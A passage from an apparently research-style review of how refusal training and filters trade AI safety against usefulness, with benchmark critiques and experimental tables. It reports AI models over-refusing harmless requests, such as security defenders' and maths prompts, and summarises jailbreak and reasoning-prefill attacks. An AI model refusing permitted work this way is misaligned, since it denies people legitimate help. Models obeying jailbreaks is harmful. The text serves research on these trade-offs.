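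Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be both helpful and safe. The instruction increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. For each additional point of toxic prompts refused, GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore refused about 1.6 more points of harmless prompts, and Mistral Large about 0.5. These results compare only two settings, with and without the instruction, so they don't show how refusals change between them. A milder instruction might have given GPT-3.5 Turbo most of the protection with far fewer added refusals of harmless prompts, but testing this would take four or five settings.

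A developer choosing between two methods needs to compare their utility at the same level of protection. Many comparisons of defences don't do this. In OR-Bench, a defence that puts worked examples into the prompt led to the most refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts, while SmoothLLM added few of either. These results don't show which method is better, because a weaker version of the first defence might have matched SmoothLLM's protection and refused fewer harmless prompts than SmoothLLM did.

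Matching also needs precise measurement. When the weaker filter in the bell-curve example is set to catch about 95% of harmful requests, each additional point of protection blocks about 3.6 more points of harmless requests. A test with only 200 harmful prompts measures protection with a standard error of about 1.5 points, which alone makes the comparison of utility uncertain by more than 5 points.

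Two versions of a product sometimes happen to score the same on a safety test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every request in RefusalBench's most dangerous tier, but refusals in the benign tier rose from 32.9% with Opus 4.5 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues conclude that users lost a great deal and that detection of dangerous requests did not improve. The results clearly show the loss, but they are weaker evidence about detection, because a test that both versions pass perfectly cannot show an improvement. Opus 4.7 may have stopped disguised requests that the test did not include. Weidener and colleagues also attribute the refusals to Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, so this is a comparison of two products and not necessarily of two sets of model weights.

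Comparing different models is the most common way to measure the loss, and the weakest. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal), and concluded that most models trade over-refusal for safety. But the correlation would also appear if more cautious companies trained their models to refuse more of everything, even if a better method could have avoided the loss. It also doesn't show how large the loss is, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the models and could be 0.89 whether their over-refusal rates differ by 2 points or by 90.

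The 32 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from eight families, and models in the same family share training methods and data. The harmless prompts came from the hard subset, which contains only prompts that leading models had already refused. The toxic prompts were about 600 plain requests, so the safety axis measures how often models refuse blunt requests, not how well they resist disguised ones.

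Newer results conflict. Weidener and colleagues' published rates for 19 models imply a rank correlation of about 0.88 between refusals in the benign tier and refusals in the most dangerous tier. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, with 21 models, found almost no relationship between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. A general law connecting safety and over-refusal should hold across different models and prompts.

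### One score for both

Developers and researchers often want a single number for ranking models. The simplest is a weighted average:

$$\text{Score} = \lambda \cdot \text{Protection} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{Utility},$$

where Protection is the share of harmful requests refused, Utility is the share of harmless requests answered, and $\lambda$ is the weight on protection. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that refuses everything scores 0.5. So does a model that answers everything, and so does one that decides by tossing a coin. A reader who sees 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 may take it for a mediocre model when it could be a useless one.

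Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A model that refuses every request scores 0, which is a more sensible baseline. But J is twice the $\lambda = 0.5$ score, minus 1, so it ranks models in the same order and weights errors the same way.

That valuation is easy to overlook because the score uses percentages and not numbers of requests. If a fraction $h$ of real requests is harmful, stopping one more harmful request adds as much to the score as answering

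$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{1-h}{h}$$

more harmless ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and one harmful request in 10,000, the figure is 9,999. Filter B in the first section's table shows the effect. At its medium setting it blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and at its strict setting 99% and 6%. Both settings score 0.965, even though at that rate of harm the strict setting blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests per million to stop four more harmful ones. Few people who choose $\lambda = 0.5$ will have thought about that price.

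Changing the harmful test set can also greatly change a combined score. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8% of RefusalBench's benign requests and 17.0% of those in the most dangerous tier, so its J is only about 0.13 when that tier is the harmful test set. But requests in that tier still have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might serve as an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, which Gemini refused 96% of the time. Using those requests to measure protection raises J to about 0.92.

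*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) tested seven defences against jailbreaks on several models. It averaged accuracy, attack success and false refusals across the models, then combined the three averages into one index. It concluded that fine-tuning performed best overall but its effectiveness varied between models. A developer who uses only one of those models would learn more from that model's three separate figures than from the index.

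Publishing the whole trade-off curve lets readers apply their own weights instead of relying on one chosen for them. If two methods' curves cross, neither method is better at every setting. If a report has room for only one number, the false positive rate at a stated level of protection is easier to interpret than a weighted average. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends a similar rule for public bodies that buy AI systems, with a hard limit on severely harmful help and a separate tolerance for false refusals. Checking whether a model meets such a limit requires a large test, because a model that refuses all of 200 harmful prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1.5%.

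### How the measures themselves fail

Researchers do not agree on what a refusal is. If someone asks how to smash a piñata and the model only suggests decorating it, XSTest counts that as a full refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) would not, because it counts a refusal only when the model explicitly says that it cannot or will not do something. It would also count a response that says this and then gives the whole answer. In RefusalBench, counting hedged and partial answers as refusals raises the refusal rate for benign requests from 20.0% to 38.0%.

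Many studies use software to label responses. A program that searches for stock phrases needs little compute, but it can overcount or undercount refusals. Across Jordan's prompts, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two judge models agreed on a refusal for only 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. A classifier that looks for harmful content is even worse for this purpose. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless question is itself safe text, so such a classifier will label it "safe" and miss the over-refusal.

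Judge models do better, but their errors matter most when refusals are rare. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven automatic scorers on 2,250 XSTest responses that people had labelled. The best scorer agreed with the human label 95.1% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 97.9% of the time. It also counted about 5.8% of non-refusals as refusals. If it made errors at the same rate on a model that refused 1% of harmless prompts, the measured refusal rate would be nearly 7%, and most of that would be the judge's error.

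Scoring only the model's text can also miss a large part of the protection. Jordan separated refusals that Opus 5 wrote from requests that Anthropic's classifier stopped.

| Test set | Stopped by the classifier | Refused in Opus 5's own words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% |
| FalseReject | 13.0% | 15.7% | 28.7% |
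| HarmBench, harmful prompts | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% |

Judged on its text alone, Opus 5 has the lowest OR-Bench refusal rate of the six models and looks the least safe on HarmBench. Counting the classifier's blocks changes both results. Retraining the model would address only about a quarter of the over-refusal on OR-Bench, because the classifier causes the rest.

Test sets also become less informative once developers use them to improve their models. Röttger reports in *Tackling Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used XSTest to test and improve their models. XSTest was published for that purpose, and some of the improvement is surely real. But low refusal rates in 2026 could reflect better judgement, familiarity with the test's 250 public sentences, or both. The higher rates on FalseReject do not settle the question, because its prompts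 may be harder. A cleaner test would be to write new prompts of the same ten kinds as those in XSTest and see whether models refuse them more often than the old ones.

Developers can train against a fixed list of attacks in the same way, which makes protection look better than it is. Scoring can also make protection look worse than it is. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* cites a finding from StrongREJECT, a 2024 test of jailbreaks, that simple checks overstated attackers' success by counting every response without a refusal, even vague or useless ones. Such a check would count a defence as failing if it made the model answer attacks with nonsense.

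Some safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard benchmarks. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models (about 71% in this case). Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The rank correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

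Jailbreak tests, by contrast, had negative correlations with capability, from −28% to −43%, so Ren and colleagues' criticism does not apply to attack success rates in the way it applies to TruthfulQA. Tests of knowledge useful for weapons had stronger negative correlations, from −81% to −88%, because models that know less get higher safety scores.

Both patterns can distort a cross-model study of how much protections reduce usefulness. If the study uses TruthfulQA as its safety score, safety and usefulness will appear to rise together, whatever the models' protections do. If it uses the weapons-knowledge tests, a steep trade-off will appear even among models with no protections. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Researchers would have to recalculate these correlations as models change, because the published figures cover models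 from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues suspected that some older robustness tests had once measured something distinct but now tracked general ability.

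## What does training a model to refuse cost?

Refusal training changes the model itself, so the model may decline harmless requests and may also get worse at the tasks it still attempts.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful requests and pair each one with a refusal. They add harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. They then train the model further on both sets, adjusting its weights to minimise

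$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j).$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ its refusal, while $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y_a$ its answer. The loss $\ell$ is larger when the model assigns the wanted response a lower probability. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the model learns only from refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, and a program rewards the acceptable ones.

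Neither method marks which part of a harmful request made it harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The request is harmful because the video is deceptive, but the model also learns to associate refusal with making videos and with the phrase "Can you help me". The researchers call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

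To test the idea, they had GPT-4o strip the harmful part from each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They trained an "uncensored" Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before training, and afterward refused all of them with $\alpha = 1$ and 71% with $\alpha = 0.2$. It also refused 45% of looser paraphrases, which dropped details such as the cabinet, with $\alpha = 0.2$, compared with 2% before training.

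If triggers cause the problem, harmless examples should help most when they contain the same triggers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with 248 examples built from the stripped requests.

| Uncensored Llama 3 | Ordinary chat requests refused (Koala) | School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) |
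|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Trained with 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Trained with 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The general examples left a model that refused nearly all school maths. The matched examples almost removed that problem, although the model still refused four times as many ordinary chat requests as before training. (Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but their own figures don't support this.)

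The matched examples also gave slightly less protection than the general ones. Compared with the untrained model, training on the matched examples raised the refusal rate by 78 percentage points on harmful requests and 16 points on ordinary ones. Training on the general examples instead raised it by another 7 points on harmful requests and another 36 on ordinary ones. Some training sets were worse on both measures. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the loosest paraphrases, the model refused more ordinary requests and fewer harmful ones than it did with moderately loose paraphrases.

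Reinforcement learning led to fewer refusals of everyday requests. With the same uncensored Llama 3 and the same general examples, it produced a model that refused no school maths problems and only 6.7% of ordinary chat requests. That model still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, so a developer who tested only everyday requests would have missed the problem. All these rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which can miscount both refusals and successful attacks.

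Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that models that reason before answering mostly don't look past surface cues. A small classifier could predict whether a model would refuse from the model's internal state at the first token, before any visible reasoning, with about 88% balanced accuracy (the average of the classifier's accuracy on refusals and on answers). Existing methods meant to make models deliberate about safety mainly made them refuse more harmless requests.

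### What refusals cost people who defend computers

Computer security is a hard case for refusal training because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024, so the refusal rates may not hold for current models.

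Overall, the models refused outright, deflected or gave generic answers that avoided useful detail on 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, which overstates how often the models refused outright.

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
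| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The automatic refusal detector overcounted refusals. In a check of 200 responses, it flagged 50% as refusals, while human reviewers flagged 35%. Its refusal rates are therefore best read as upper limits. Simple scaling can't correct them, because a sample with so many refusals doesn't represent the full set of conversations.

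Prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained such a word and that these prompts account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, so matching on the listed words would not explain the other seven in eight. Part of the gap may also reflect what the students were asking for, because the study did not compare versions of the same prompt with and without these words.

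Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt scored 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while one that used only attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57. The models seem to react to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests. This fits Xue and colleagues' account of triggers better than reacting to a list of forbidden words would.

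The models refused students more often when their prompts included signs of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition or a "blue team" (the defending side). They refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the rest. When a language model rewrote the prompts to remove those signs, refusals fell to 13.7%. In one case, Llama declined to help write a tool that tries default passwords across a network for a "cybersecurity competition try-out", then gave a full answer when the prompt called the try-out a "challenge". Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make them. The rewriting test is stronger evidence than the raw comparison, but resending the original prompts as a control would make it stronger, since models sometimes answer on a second try.

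The highest rate in the study, 50%, came from prompts with both attack words and a claim of authorisation. The other rates imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

The model can't check this claim, just as it can't check the nurse's claim about her job, so discounting the claim may be reasonable. Approving customers in advance, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, avoids the problem because an attacker can't gain access just by typing a false claim.

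### What refusal training costs in ability

The idea that safety training weakens a model predates current reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the term "alignment tax" to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Early work examined training on human preferences in general, which covers much more than refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and reports that averaging the weights of different versions of a model ("model merging") worked best of the remedies one study compared.

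*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights after pretraining and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead starts from the reasoning model as it stood just before safety training. The choice of starting point can change the sign of the result, as the best-known experiment on reasoning models shows.

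Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested safety training on s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length. The reasoning training had raised its average on three maths and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully, from 16.7% to 60.4%. They then fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, using one of two datasets. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-line reasoning ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples have long reasoning about the request before the refusal.

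Training on DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers to 0.8% and average accuracy to 32.5%. Training on SafeChain reduced harmful answers only to 30.8%, but accuracy stayed higher, at 56.3%. That was 7 points lower than the reasoning model's accuracy before safety training, but almost 16 points higher than the original model's accuracy before reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built on the same base model, but this time reported only accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

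| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after DirectRefusal | Harmful answers after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

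Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points without making it safer. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point with the same data. SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training examples reduce accuracy less when they resemble the model's own writing.

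Their recipe was also unusually harsh because it included no harmless examples, which amounts to setting $\alpha = 1$ in Xue and colleagues' formula. A model trained that way might refuse maths problems, and each refusal would count as a wrong answer on an accuracy test. Some of the "lost reasoning" could therefore be over-refusal, which is probably easier to fix. Huang and colleagues also note that their results may not carry over to safety training by reinforcement learning.

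Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several safety methods on smaller reasoning models in *First Token Matters*, with mixed results. SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a drop that could be due to chance on a test of about 200 questions. On Qwen3-8B it raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.6%, but harmful answers on StrongREJECT also rose, from 5.8% to 38.3%. STAR-1, another set of 1,000 safety examples, removed nearly all harmful answers from both models, but lowered GPQA accuracy by 2.6 points on the DeepSeek model and 10.6 points on Qwen3-8B. The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the combination of data and model, so a single figure would be misleading.

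*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) found little loss with a different method. After safety training, the scores of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and rose by 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that long chains of reasoning got worse, because none of the paper's five benchmarks requires them.

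*ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on the idea that training a model on its own writing does less damage. The method steers a model toward refusal so that it generates its own safety examples, then trains it on them. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this made the model safer than a standard form of reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness* defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The second position fits these experiments better, because a few models lost nothing measurable on particular tests. However, some of those models were no safer, and many of the tests are too small to rule out losses of a few points.

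### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness by changing what training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a failure of ordinary refusal training. The company's o3 model gave full instructions when asked, in dry technical language, for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away. It refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. The model had learned to base its refusals on the user's apparent intent, even though the danger was in the information requested.

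Safe-completion training grades the answer. One reward model scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, with severe violations at 0 and borderline ones in between. Another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The model receives

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

As an invented example, suppose a full answer to the firework question scores $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal scores $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and an answer that explains the safety standards and suggests asking the manufacturer scores $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours the third response. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, responded roughly like the third.

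Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from real ChatGPT use.

| Comparison | Training | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
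| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Products | o3, refusals | 85% | 32% |
| Products | GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is the better evidence for the method, and it shows gains in both safety and helpfulness. The remaining failures were also less severe. In the controlled comparison, reviewers rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the controlled comparison the new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

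OpenAI's automatic helpfulness scores are less convincing. They average only over answers that the grader called safe, so when o3 gives a legitimate fireworks technician a complete answer that the grader calls unsafe, that answer is left out. The grading scale also gives a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a refusal with safety advice 2, much as the training reward does. Part of the gain of more than one point on malicious prompts may therefore reflect politer refusals. The human comparison doesn't leave out answers graded unsafe, and it is less affected by how refusals are scored. But it uses ordinary prompts from the same pool, so it shows that the gain holds with a different judge without testing whether it holds against attackers who adapt to the new training.

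### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to make a model's reasoning matter to its answer. They reward the model for helpfulness on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, they reward it for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for ending with a safe answer. They hope that a model that has considered the worst reading of an ambiguous request can better tell whether that reading is right.

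The first attempt gave the whole response one combined reward. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, and this spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response solved this. Capping the reward for harmful reasoning also limits the incentive to make that reasoning more harmful.

The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a measure combining resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts. The same base model scored 0.892 with a reward for the final answer alone. Kim and Kumar plot the two rates separately but print only their quadratic mean,

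$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{defence}^2 + \text{compliance}^2}{2}}.$$

This formula favours models that do well on one axis and poorly on the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, compared with 0.5 on a plain average. A gain of 0.038 could therefore come mostly from one axis.

The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, none of which Kim and Kumar used in training. However, a tenth of their harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench, which contains similar questions. They also tested an attack that supplies the opening sentences of the model's reasoning. On two sets of harmful prompts, SEAR's final answers scored 0.901 and 0.815 for safety, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the answer-only version. The attack is new, but SEAR was trained to recover from harmful reasoning.

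The method can leave harmful text in the model's reasoning, which these scores don't measure. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model reasons through a blackmail scheme before refusing to help. A company could hide that reasoning from users, but anyone running an open model could read it.

### Changing a single token

Yang and colleagues trace one cause of unsafe answers to the start of a reasoning model's response. While the model reads a harmful prompt, its internal activity points partly toward refusal, much as it does in a related model without reasoning training. When the model writes its first token, usually "Okay" or something similar, this refusal signal drops sharply. Forcing an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to begin its response with a safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut the attack success rate on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 37% to about 4%.

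Their method, SafeToken, replaces the word with a learned vector of 4,096 numbers without changing any of the model's weights. They compared it with SafeChain, STAR-1, and two methods that make the model begin with a sentence about thinking of safety first. One inserts the sentence, and the other, SafePath, trains the model to write it. The table lists the DeepSeek model's results in order of success on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

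| Method | Jailbreaks that succeed | XSTest safe prompts refused | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 5.2% | 46.0% |
| SafeChain | 37.3% | 3.6% | 42.4% |
| Inserted safety sentence | 29.8% | 22.4% | 41.4% |
| SafeToken | 23.2% | 11.6% | 42.9% |
| STAR-1 | 7.8% | 25.2% | 43.4% |
| SafePath | 0.8% | 74.8% | 43.4% |

SafeToken is clearly better than the inserted sentence, since it stops more jailbreaks and refuses fewer safe prompts. It protects less than STAR-1 but also refuses fewer safe prompts, so it might just be a more lenient point on the same trade-off curve. GPQA accuracy barely varies between the methods, even though refusals of safe prompts vary twentyfold.

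SafeToken's protection only partly carries over to attacks it was not trained on. It cut successful plain requests on StrongREJECT by 94% but successful jailbreaks by only 54%. SafeToken also does not outperform other methods on every model. On Qwen3-8B, SafePath let through fewer jailbreaks than SafeToken (14.7% against 16.4%) and refused fewer safe prompts (9.2% against 11.2%).

### Whom do the refusals stop?

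Talos, the threat-research group at the network company Cisco, argues that refusals in security work favour attackers. Defenders who rely on a cloud model lose time whenever it refuses to analyse malware, while attackers can choose an open-weight model that seldom refuses or remove the safety training from one that refuses more often. Talos cites the July 2026 attack in which an unreleased OpenAI model compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main cloud model Hugging Face used refused to help with the investigation. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response, and few organisations could have switched as easily.

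Talos recommends that security teams measure their refusal rates and consider routing refused requests to a less restricted model that they control. That would restore most of the usefulness that defenders lose to refusals, but an attacker could set up the same arrangement.

Refusals give less protection when attackers have good alternatives, and Talos says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If the best restricted model can still do something that no open model can, refusing may deny attackers real help, which might justify a delay for defenders.

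A developer can also reply that some refusals matter far more than others. The last few harmful requests that a model learns to refuse are likely to be well disguised, and people who disguise their requests well may be more capable of using the answers. Yuan and colleagues partly support this argument for biology, where most high-risk questions could equally come from legitimate researchers and a fully detailed answer could help someone cause serious harm. If the developer is right, a few extra points of protection could justify refusing many harmless requests, even as many as Xue and colleagues' results imply. But Yuan and colleagues prefer general answers to more refusals, because they think refusing everything related to dangerous biology would block a large volume of legitimate research and teaching.

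General answers may be more useful to a biology student than to a security team in the middle of an attack. Campbell and colleagues count generic guidance without usable detail as a form of refusal, but the same response can score 2 or 3 out of 4 on Yuan and colleagues' scale. A developer who replaced refusals with safe completions could therefore report a large gain in helpfulness while the refusal rate for defenders, as Campbell and colleagues measure it, stayed the same.

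## What do filters placed around a model cost?

A developer can also put filters around a model without changing its weights. The same model can then run with and without a filter, which makes the loss of usefulness easier to measure than with refusal training. A filter can block a harmless request or garble it so that the model answers it badly.

### Ways to filter without retraining

The simplest filters apply a fixed rule to the input. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, and blocks anything above a threshold. For a prompt of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

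$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Ordinary prose scores low and strings of random characters score high.

Other filters check the output. LlamaGuard, a separate model made by Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe, while Self-Exam prompts the original model to judge its own answer.

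Several defences add text to the prompt. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to respond responsibly, PriorityGoal adds one to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and In-Context Defense (ICD) adds examples of good refusals. Self-Paraphrase has the model reword the request before answering it, and Retokenization breaks the words in the request into smaller pieces. Intention Analysis has the model first state what the user wants, while Self-Defend has it first decide whether the request is harmful. SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt.

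### Eleven defences on six small models

*When LLM Defenses Backfire*, published in July 2026, tested these eleven defences on small open models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. It measured how often each model accepted XSTest's unsafe prompts, and how often it refused XSTest's safe prompts and ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. For three of the models, it also measured accuracy on school maths (GSM8K), instruction-following, and the health, law and maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 8B.

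| Defence | Unsafe prompts accepted | Ordinary requests fully refused | School maths correct | Health questions correct | Response time (none = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 53% | 1.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 7.0% | 42.9% | 81% | 53% | 1.1 |
| LlamaGuard | 6.0% | 2.8% | 81% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Intention Analysis | 2.0% | 9.1% | 62% | 18% | 1.3 |
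| Self-Paraphrase | 31.5% | 5.1% | 64% | 12% | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 51% | 6.0 |

With the perplexity filter, all six models refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 2.8% without it, although the filter showed no apparent harm on the exams. Average acceptance of unsafe prompts fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The filter probably blocked so many ordinary requests but let exam questions through because exam questions are edited prose, whereas people often type short, misspelt or half-finished requests.

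The study nevertheless recommends rule-based filters such as this one as often the "safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little delay. But this filter refused two in five ordinary requests, and an assistant that did so would not keep many users. The study also concludes that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest than on ordinary requests, yet the perplexity filter showed the opposite pattern, refusing only 12% to 20% of XSTest's safe prompts. A looser threshold might have avoided most of the filter's refusals. The study reports only one setting, so its results may reflect a badly chosen threshold more than a problem with perplexity filters in general.

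LlamaGuard lowered scores mainly in certain subjects. Llama's score on health questions fell from 53% to 15%, and its score on law questions fell from 31% to 9%, about the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. Its maths scores barely changed. The other two models tested on these exams showed the same pattern. Later versions of LlamaGuard treat specialised medical and legal advice as a hazard, which might explain the drops, though the study does not investigate the cause.

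In exchange for this loss, Llama with LlamaGuard accepted 6% of unsafe prompts instead of 7.5%, a difference of three prompts in 200. DeepSeek and Gemma accepted about 2 percentage points more with LlamaGuard in place. A checker that can only block answers cannot make a model accept more, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. The study suggests output checkers such as LlamaGuard for consumer applications that must balance safety and usability, but its results give little reason to use one in a health app.

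Self-Defend gave by far the most protection. It cut acceptance of unsafe prompts to between 0% and 8.5%, but the loss in usefulness varied widely between models.

| Model | Unsafe prompts accepted, before → after | XSTest safe prompts fully refused, before → after | Ordinary requests fully refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 8.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% | 1.6% → 29.9% |
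| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% → 0% | 6.4% → 53.2% | 2.8% → 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 1.6% → 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 2.0% → 67.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 2.8% → 6.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 1.6% → 36.6% |

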